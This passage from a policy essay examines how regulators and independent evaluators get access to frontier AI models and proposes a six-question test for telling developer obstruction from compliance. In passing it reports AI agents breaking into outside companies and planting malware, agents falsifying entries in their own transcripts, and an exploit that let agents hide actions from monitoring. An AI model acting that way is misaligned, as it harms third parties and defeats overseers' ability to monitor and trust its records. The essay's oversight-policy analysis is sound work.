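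The Commission also has to be able to check the information it receives. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That seems enough staff to question developers, but it is much less certain that they could rerun the tests of a dozen large ones.

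### Evaluations by the Commission

*Article 92* allows the European Commission to test a model itself, either to check compliance when a developer's answers under Article 91 are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. A developer that sends long, reassuring and plausible answers could therefore make it harder for the Commission to justify testing on the first ground. The second ground does not require the answers to be insufficient.

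Before these powers took effect, the Commission had to negotiate access to models. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was willing to give EU bodies access to a model, though it was not yet clear which bodies, and that cooperation with Anthropic proved harder.

The Act's vague wording on access left much open to dispute. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added detailed rules in July 2026. The rules cover many of the ways a developer can give access that doesn't work.

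The Commission must specify in its decision the technical means of access, the components it wants to see and the time limit. It can set minimum speeds, which would prevent delays like the 200 seconds per answer in X's advertising archive. Access can extend to weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can make the developer turn off any logging that would reveal the test questions, which addresses half of the mutual privacy problem. Above all, developers must ensure that no technical or other constraints "materially impede an appropriate evaluation".

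That last clause directly bans formal compliance without effective access. It also addresses the complaint that an unwritten usability standard takes companies by surprise, since this standard is written and the Commission must say beforehand what it needs. Lawyers can still argue about "materially" and "appropriate", but a developer that delivered an unusable interface could no longer claim that the rule required only an interface.

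The rules are weaker on records. Article 92 gives access to the model, so the Commission would have to request transcripts of past tests or incidents under Article 91. An inquiry like the one into the Hugging Face attack would require both powers.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with the developer or another developer in at least the preceding 12 months. Such contracts don't disqualify an expert, but they will complicate some appointments. METR and Apollo Research, for instance, know how to do this work partly because developers have given them access. The experts must also keep what they learn confidential, so the findings of even a thorough evaluation could go unpublished.

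The Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens a formal case if it finds on first examination that a developer broke the Act and the matter is urgent. As of late November 2026, it was still asking questions, and the open letter was urging it to proceed to evaluations and fines where the answers warranted them.

### The code of practice on outside evaluators

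The code of practice is the only part of the EU system that routinely brings in outside evaluators. Companies can sign it to show that they meet the Act's requirements, and the Commission must take their commitments into account when setting a fine. Under its safety chapter, signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests.

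A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and couldn't find one. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 working days. A developer that can't find an evaluator has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

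The second exception makes sense in a field with few evaluators, but a developer could abuse it. The developer could publish a call with a short testing period, strict secrecy and little model access, wait 20 days and report truthfully that no suitable evaluator had accepted. The wording doesn't clearly rule this out, because it mostly concerns whether the developer searched, not the terms it offered. The Commission could detect this abuse by asking for the call and the correspondence with applicants, and its first requests did cover external evaluations.

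Even if the evaluation goes ahead, the public may hear little about it. Signatories send their full safety reports to the AI Office, but they promise to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they can leave out commercially sensitive material.

### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, the oldest in force, has applied since January 2026. As enacted, it places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Whenever they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

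SB 53 does not give anyone access to models or evaluation transcripts. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a large developer, though a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk would also damage the company's reputation.

The developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows, and keep the full text for five years. These terms are better than those METR and Redwood accepted for their July pilot at OpenAI, which barred them from disclosing that OpenAI had removed anything. But no independent person has to compare the published text with the full one. A developer could label every important number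 a trade secret, and readers would know how much was missing but couldn't judge whether the label was right.

#### Which incidents count

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law counts only four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
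- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The same law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

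Under this definition, a developer wouldn't have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless somebody got hurt. The incidents of summer 2026 mostly seem to fall outside it too. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies months before anyone noticed, stealing data in one case and planting malware in another. Nobody was injured. The attack on Hugging Face involved a clear loss of control, but it didn't injure anyone either. The agents falsified some entries in their own transcripts, which might count as deceiving the developer, but OpenAI could argue that these were small tests and showed no increase in catastrophic risk.

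A narrow definition keeps serious incidents from being lost among reports of every odd event, which state officials may not have the staff to read. But if only events that cause injury count, whether an event is reported depends as much on luck as on danger, since the same escape from a test environment may harm nobody one month and many people the next. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries.

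New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed its own law, SB 315.

On 3 September 2026, the lead sponsors of all three laws called on developers to agree on a framework for pacing their work that third parties could independently verify. The sponsors stressed that they don't see this as a replacement for legislation (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Their request suggests that they don't expect their own laws to deliver that kind of verification soon.

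#### California's training-data law

A separate California law on training data, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post "high-level summaries" of their datasets (*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, 2026). The first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic gave general descriptions and did not name specific datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

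These filings are hard to call obstruction, because they provide the general information the drafters asked for. The EU's phrase, "sufficiently detailed", gives a regulator much more basis for challenging a filing, since the regulator can ask what the detail should be sufficient for.

### Federal proposals and a secret framework

Federal law still leaves developers largely free to decide what outsiders see. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would create licensed "independent verification organisations" to judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Freedman and Hadfield support the bill, arguing that the public knows about the hacking incidents only because the companies disclosed them. That fits the Anthropic incidents well, but it isn't quite true of the attack on Hugging Face, whose own security team noticed suspicious activity.

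Licensing could make verifiers less dependent on invitations if developers had to hire one and couldn't easily drop a critical one. It would help less if the verifier reviewed only the written framework, because checking whether the company followed its testing plan requires logs and model access. Freedman and Hadfield don't discuss what a verifier could see or publish, and the value of the scheme depends heavily on both.

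The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and its terms are vague enough that a company could comply by hiring an assessor, showing the assessor little and keeping the findings private.

In August 2026 the administration told a handful of technology companies that it would not publish the federal framework for reviewing advanced models before release, according to Semafor. Officials also said they would hold a public event to promote the framework. The reviews are voluntary, and some in the industry worried that companies not invited to the briefing wouldn't volunteer for a process they knew nothing about.

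The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn which companies the framework covered, what criteria the reviewers used, or who the "trusted partners" with early access were. It accepted that the government should hide details that could help an attacker, but saw no reason to hide the definition of a covered model. The objection seems right whatever one thinks of regulation, because a developer could truthfully advertise that it had passed the review, and its customers could not find out whether the reviewers had spent a month trying to break the model or had only read its documentation.

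### New York City's hiring law

The laws on frontier models are too new to show how companies behave under them over several years. New York City has enforced a narrower law, Local Law 144, since July 2023. It covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

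For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found 18 reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers appeared to have posted an audit.

But the figure isn't a compliance rate, because the law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer without a report may use no such tool, may have concluded that a manager's final say puts its tool outside the law, or may be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which. An employer can therefore avoid the law by privately adopting a convenient reading that it never has to defend.

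The city's own enforcement didn't resolve the ambiguity. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied on complaints and had received two in two years, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants who were never told about the tool wouldn't know to complain.

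When a model lacks the training-data summary that the EU requires, outsiders often can't tell whether the developer is in breach, has until 2027 to publish one, or regards the model as a variant of another. The European Commission also depends partly on complaints from copyright holders, who may not know that a developer used their work. However, it has the power to ask every developer directly, and has begun to use it. It could remove most of the remaining doubt with little effort by requiring any developer that considers a model exempt to say so publicly and give the reason.

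## A test for telling obstruction from compliance

Outsiders can usually see what access a developer gave them but not why, so a practical test for obstruction should rest on what they can observe.

The first step is to write down, in one sentence, what question the access duty exists to answer and for whom, taking both from the duty's wording or from whoever imposed it. The question must be one that a release could settle, such as "Did the model pass 300 of these 500 tasks?" If the question were "Is the model safe?", every developer would fail the test, because no release could settle it. The test then has six questions.

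1. Is the release complete for the stated question?
2. Is it in the form the developer itself uses?
3. Did it arrive in time?
4. Can qualified outsiders get it at a bearable cost?
5. May they publish what they find?
6. Is each restriction justified, and was a milder one available?

The questions about completeness, form, timing, cost and publication test whether the access works. One bad answer can be enough to show that it doesn't, so averaging the answers makes no sense. For example, a perfect archive is useless to the court if it arrives a year after the trial. The question about justification is used to determine whether a failure counts as obstruction.

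### Measuring the answers

| Question | Measure | A result the developer should have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Share of the published results that outsiders can recompute | Outsiders can recompute the coding scores but none of the safety scores |
| Form | Time an outsider needs to find a named record, against the time the developer's engineer needs | A day against a minute |
| Timing | Median delay from request to usable delivery, and the delay for the slowest tenth | Delivery after the decision that the access was meant to inform |
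| Cost | Approval rate with reasons for rejection, price, and hours needed against hours allowed | Most rejections rest on conditions that the duty doesn't contain |
| Publication | Share of findings that the developer cleared, and the length of its review | Evaluators may not say that the developer removed something |
| Justification | Share of restrictions with a specific reason, and share of sampled redactions that an independent reader upholds | One reason covers everything |

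The numbers need interpreting, as X's 4.7% approval rate did. A median delay of 30 days is harmless for an academic replication but too long for a two-week pre-release test.

The measure for form is the easiest to apply. The outsider names a run, and both sides time how long they take to find its record. If the developer's engineer uses an internal search tool that can't be used off the premises, the developer can export the same records with labels or let the outsider use the tool on site. The EU's rules on model evaluations apply a similar standard by letting the Commission ask for any level of access that the developer's own staff have.

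Counting redactions can mislead, because a developer may have had the power to block a review that it left unredacted. Anthropic held the right to veto METR's review of part of its August 2026 risk report and to redact any of it, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed only minor points after Anthropic commented. Anyone applying the test should record both the developer's power over a review and how the developer used it.

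Outside reviewers can also leave open whether a developer was justified in withholding evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines another Anthropic report that relied heavily on non-public evidence. METR assessed whether the report gave adequate information for its claims, but not whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

### What six days of reading can find

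A short visit can look generous until the hours needed are compared with the hours allowed. Suppose a developer lets three people read 10,000 transcripts on its premises for six eight-hour days. At 15 minutes per transcript, reading them all would take 2,500 hours, but the visit allows only 144.

3 people × 6 days × 8 hours × 4 transcripts = 576 transcripts

That is 5.8% of the total. Now suppose that ten of the 10,000 show the model doing something seriously wrong. If the readers choose their 576 at random, each bad transcript has about a 94.2% chance of escaping them, and the chance that all ten escape is

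0.942¹⁰ ≈ 0.55

The visit will more likely than not end with a clean report. To cut the chance of missing all ten to 5%, the readers would need to read about 2,590 transcripts. That would take roughly 650 hours, or 27 working days for the three of them, which is four and a half times what the developer allowed.

Six days would be plenty of time to find a common problem. If 100 transcripts showed the misconduct, the same sample would miss them all only about 0.3% of the time. An evaluator can therefore judge whether six days is enough only by stating how rare the misconduct they are looking for is. An evaluator who reads 576 transcripts and finds nothing should report that up to about 50 bad ones could plausibly remain.

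Search tools improve the odds of finding bad transcripts more than extra days do. Suppose a program flags 1,000 suspicious transcripts, including only five of the ten bad ones. Visitors who spend their six days reading a random 576 of the flagged transcripts will miss all five between 1% and 2% of the time. A developer that bans search software from the reading room could therefore raise the chance of a false all-clear from under 2% to 55% while still allowing the same six days. The program could also overlook all ten, as the AI readers in the Hugging Face inquiry overlooked things, so the visitors should keep some hours for transcripts it didn't flag.

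Fifteen minutes is also optimistic. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading. Three people could not finish three transcripts of a million tokens each in six days.

The October arrangement between METR and Anthropic lets evaluators review much more. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. In a quarter with 60 working days, six people could read all 10,000 transcripts at 15 minutes each and have about 380 hours left over. But an AI company produces far more than 10,000 transcripts in a quarter, and the evaluators have other work. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants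 independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the team will spend most of its capacity just keeping up. He calls assurance about the areas that auditors never reach "sampling error dressed up as assurance". That criticism is fair if evaluators read whatever comes to hand and then vouch for the whole company. If they instead read a random sample and state its size, they are claiming less, and readers can judge how much the sample supports.

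### Who has to prove what

The party that holds the evidence on a point should have to produce it. An outsider can show that a duty exists, that a competent person tried a specific check and where it failed, and that the developer heard about the failure and had a reasonable time to fix it. A log of requests, dates and error messages is enough. The developer then has to explain why it imposed the restriction and why a milder one would not have worked, since only the developer knows what its secrets are and what its engineers use. US discovery law is similar. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that refuses to retrieve electronic records because of the burden has to show that the burden is real.

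A developer can meet this burden without making its secrets public by showing the material to a judge, a regulator or a reviewer whom both sides accept. If it explains itself to no one, outsiders can reasonably assume it has no good explanation.

Every complaint should have to identify a specific check that the outsider tried and failed to complete. Companies will object that the test invites harassment, since someone with a grudge could send a hundred vague complaints and demand an explanation for each. This requirement removes most of that risk because attempting a check in good faith takes work.

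A more serious weakness is that evaluators, who face a "lopsided power dynamic" according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), may not dare to complain. They could get around this by listing the hours allowed, the transcripts requested and received, and the days of review in a table in every report, whether or not they are unhappy. Because the table would always appear, including it would not be an accusation, and regulators or journalists could draw their own conclusions.

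#### What intent adds

Suppose two developers each deliver 500 transcripts without labels. One developer's new employee left the labels out by mistake, while the other's lawyers asked for them to be removed. Both deliveries are equally hard for outsiders to use, so both developers should have to deliver again and extend any deadline to make up for the lost time. Only the second should also be penalised, because it removed the labels on purpose.

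Outsiders can see some signs that a developer intends to obstruct. The developer may repeat a fault after agreeing to fix it, deny having a tool that its staff use, or fix harmless gaps quickly and embarrassing ones slowly. Any of these justifies a harsher remedy, such as making the developer pay for the wasted time or letting a court presume that the missing material would count against it.

An attempt to hinder access isn't obstruction if it has no effect. If a developer deliberately scrambles its file names and an outsider works out the pattern in an hour, the outsider still had effective access. But the attempt is a good reason for the outsider to check the rest of the delivery more carefully.

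### Five hard cases

#### A complete release that needs a supercomputer

Suppose a developer must give outsiders the means to reproduce a score. It publishes the weights, the 500 tasks and all the code, but running the evaluation once costs $200,000. The release fails on cost, at least for a university group, but the developer didn't make the model large to keep people out.

This case depends on whether the developer blocks cheaper ways to check the score. Running a random 100 of the tasks would cost $40,000 and give a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to expose a badly inflated score. The developer could also run the tasks on its own machines while the outsider watches, or publish the model's answers so that anyone can at least recompute the total. The developer has complied if it does any one of these when asked, and has obstructed if it refuses them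 all and points to the download page.

Outside funding would also help. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common assessment fund, with the first money coming from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. But a fund started by developers could end up choosing which scores outsiders can afford to check.

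#### A small firm with poor records

A five-person company might keep its test records in three cloud folders with names like "final_v2". An outsider asks for the run behind a headline score and gets all three folders. If the outsider needs a day to find the run and the company's own engineer does too, the outsider received what the company has, and the mess is not obstruction. It may still be a breach if the company's duty includes keeping orderly records.

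Disorganised records are a valid excuse only the first time, though. After going through this once, a company knows what outsiders need, and it can add a spreadsheet linking runs to scores in an afternoon. If the next model's records arrive in the same state, the company has chosen to leave them disorganised.

#### Full access under a gag

A company may let an evaluator read everything but publish nothing. If the duty to give access exists so that a regulator can act, this may be fine, provided the evaluator can tell the regulator what they found. If the company promised the public an independent assessment, the access doesn't fulfil that promise, however extensive it was. The company can nearly always choose a milder restriction, such as letting the evaluator publish the conclusion without the details or delaying the report.

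METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 comes close to this case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. But METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, say that its findings depended on redacted material, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

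Anthropic gave a specific reason for its redactions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drives the company's speedup would be commercially damaging and could show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His reason is plausible for withholding evidence about how to speed up research, but would be less so for evidence about a security failure.

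Anthropic may not have chosen the mildest restriction. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reader might have reached a different verdict. Anthropic could have shown the evidence to a second team or a government institute and let them say whether they agreed. More generally, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for anyone to audit against, because companies don't make standardised claims and there are no settled methods for testing them. On that view, an evaluator's conclusion is mostly judgment, and outsiders need to see the evidence to challenge it.

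Anthropic did not obstruct, since it had invited METR for this project, separately from its September pledge on embedded evaluators. The terms it announced in October are stricter on the company, letting METR publish without prior approval and limiting redactions to areas such as customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture. Redactions as sweeping as those in November would be harder to defend under these terms.

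OpenAI's July pilot came closer to the constructed case. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found an exploit agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, so outsiders have only OpenAI's word for this. The evaluators also could not disclose what OpenAI removed from their summary.

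#### A rich release that lacks the decisive file

Suppose a developer promises to publish all its transcripts from a safety test, and the day after the test it publishes all 10,000, well labelled and searchable. Its headline claim is that the model behaved equally well with and without monitoring. The developer withholds the file that shows which runs were monitored, so readers cannot check this claim. It has still kept its promise, because the file is not a transcript.

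The release includes 99.99% of the files, but outsiders can't recompute the one result they care about without the missing file, a list of run numbers marked "yes" or "no". A release should therefore count as complete only if outsiders can use it to answer their question. The developer has kept its promise to the letter, but this is a clear case of obstruction unless it has a good reason to withhold the file. Such a reason is very hard to imagine, since the list would not help a rival or endanger anyone.

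The outsider has a heavier burden here than in the other cases, because investigators tend to believe that the missing file is the decisive one. The outsider should have to say which result the file would settle, and how, before the developer has to explain anything.

#### Logs that never existed

A developer that kept no logs of a test has not obstructed access if it ran the test before it owed or promised anyone access. Outsiders can then ask only that people treat the score as unverified. But testing software now saves logs by default, so if a recent test has none, somebody probably switched logging off. If a company did that after accepting a duty to hand over "any logs it holds", it made sure it would have none to hand over.

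The developer could rerun the test with logging on while the model still exists, or withdraw the score, since delivering again would not fix the problem. A duty that covers records should specify how long the developer must keep them. Most of these cases would then be plain breaches.

### How the test compares with published criteria

Most published criteria concern the evaluator or the evaluator's report, so they only partly overlap with the six questions. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose in *Audit Cards* that every audit report state who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They also propose that auditors explain their justifications, assumptions and limitations. An evaluator who followed this template would publish much of what the measures for cost and completeness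 require.

Few did at the time. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 2 for a full account, 1 for a minimal one and 0 for none. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for selection and payment. Thirteen of the 20 reports included nothing on access, and none covered it fully. Many came from developers testing their own models, who may have thought their access too obvious to mention, so the low access average probably overstates the problem for outside audits. But the reports from the UK AI Security Institute and METR also scored no higher than 1 on access.

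The scores measure only how candid a report is. A report that frankly explained why nobody reviewed it would get full marks for review. An evaluator who got almost no useful access during a visit could still fill in a perfect audit card, and readers would learn exactly what went wrong. That is valuable, but someone still has to judge whether the developer had a good reason for limiting access.

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, is mainly useful for checking whether the evaluator is independent, which the six questions don't cover. It rules out organisational or financial control by the company under assessment and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. The test needs to be paired with a standard of this kind because a friendly evaluator might answer all six questions in the developer's favour.

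AI Evaluator Forum's September open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is more specific than the six questions on two points. It asks for access equivalent to that of the company's "highly privileged employees", so the tools those employees use count as the developer's own form. It also allows redaction only to protect a fixed list of interests, such as privacy, security and intellectual property, and only for a limited time. A time limit is a good way to enforce the search for milder restrictions, because the developer has to justify a redaction again once the original reason has expired.

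*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It also recommends a set route for evaluators to escalate urgent concerns. An evaluator who discovers something dangerous needs to know whom to contact that day. The six questions don't cover escalation because they are used to judge access after the fact.

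Developers' own criteria give them more discretion. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes how its member companies arrange "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose" outside assessments "where appropriate". Both phrases are reasonable, but they make it hard for anyone else to show that an assessment fell short, because the company decides what the purpose was. Canadian guidance from ISED instead asks evaluators to maximise transparency and to make it possible for others to replicate their work where feasible.

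These documents mostly describe what good access looks like. None covers delay in much depth or directly addresses whether a milder restriction would have been enough. A developer that falls short might be obstructing or might be protecting a legitimate interest, and telling which requires examining the alternatives it rejected.

### Gaming the test

Developers can try to score well on any published measure without improving access. A company that receives 200 applications for access and rejects only the ten from its critics has an approval rate of 95%. If it answers 60 of 100 requests the same day, because they ask for documents already on its website, and takes six months over the other 40, its median delay is less than a day. It could raise the share of results that outsiders can recompute by publishing 50 trivial scores with perfect records.

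*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) already makes this criticism of AEF-1, examining its checklist for ways around it. One question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company they assess or its direct competitors. By Bak-Coleman's account, one evaluator on METR's Anthropic assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR could still truthfully answer no. He cites METR's own disclosures, so METR did not hide this, but the checklist missed it. Journals usually close such gaps by also asking about recent ties. *PNAS*, which he cites, asks about the previous 48 months.

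Developers would exploit the same sort of gap in the six questions. The best defence is to let outsiders choose what to count, including which results to recompute and which records to race for. Outsiders should also see the reasons for every rejection and the delay for the slowest requests. A list of the ten rejected projects would show what kind of work the company with the 95% approval rate turned down.

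The test can still fail if the developer selects the people who apply it, because they may choose undemanding checks. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect companies than people. A certificate reading "six out of six" would be an example. Publishing the measures as figures that anyone can dispute is safer than using them as a pass mark.

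### Whether it punishes openness

Developers that share more expose themselves to more criticism. Critics can search 10,000 published transcripts for faults such as missing labels, or object that the release was late, but they can't do either when a developer publishes nothing. Anthropic's redactions became news because it had given METR access and METR could report them. A company that had refused METR access would have attracted no such story. If the test increased this disadvantage, developers would respond by sharing less.

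The test applies only where a duty exists, and only up to what the duty requires. If a company owes outsiders a score they can recompute and also gives them extra logs, it does not obstruct them merely because those logs are untidy. One generous release does not oblige it to be as generous next time. A developer should also be able to publish early with a note of known gaps.

Using the developer's own practice as the standard for form also protects small open projects, because it doesn't require a volunteer group to provide search tools it doesn't have. The standard is most demanding for rich companies with excellent internal systems, which can best afford to meet it.

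The incentive to promise little remains, however, and the test makes it slightly stronger, because a vague pledge is harder to break than a precise one. Better wording of the six questions won't remove that incentive, but lawmakers could do so by imposing the same minimum duty on every developer above a certain size, so that a company gains nothing by promising less than its rivals. Until they do, anyone who publishes results from the test should print beside them what each developer had agreed to provide. Readers could then see that one company failed two of the six questions after opening its training records, while another failed none because it had no obligation to provide anything.
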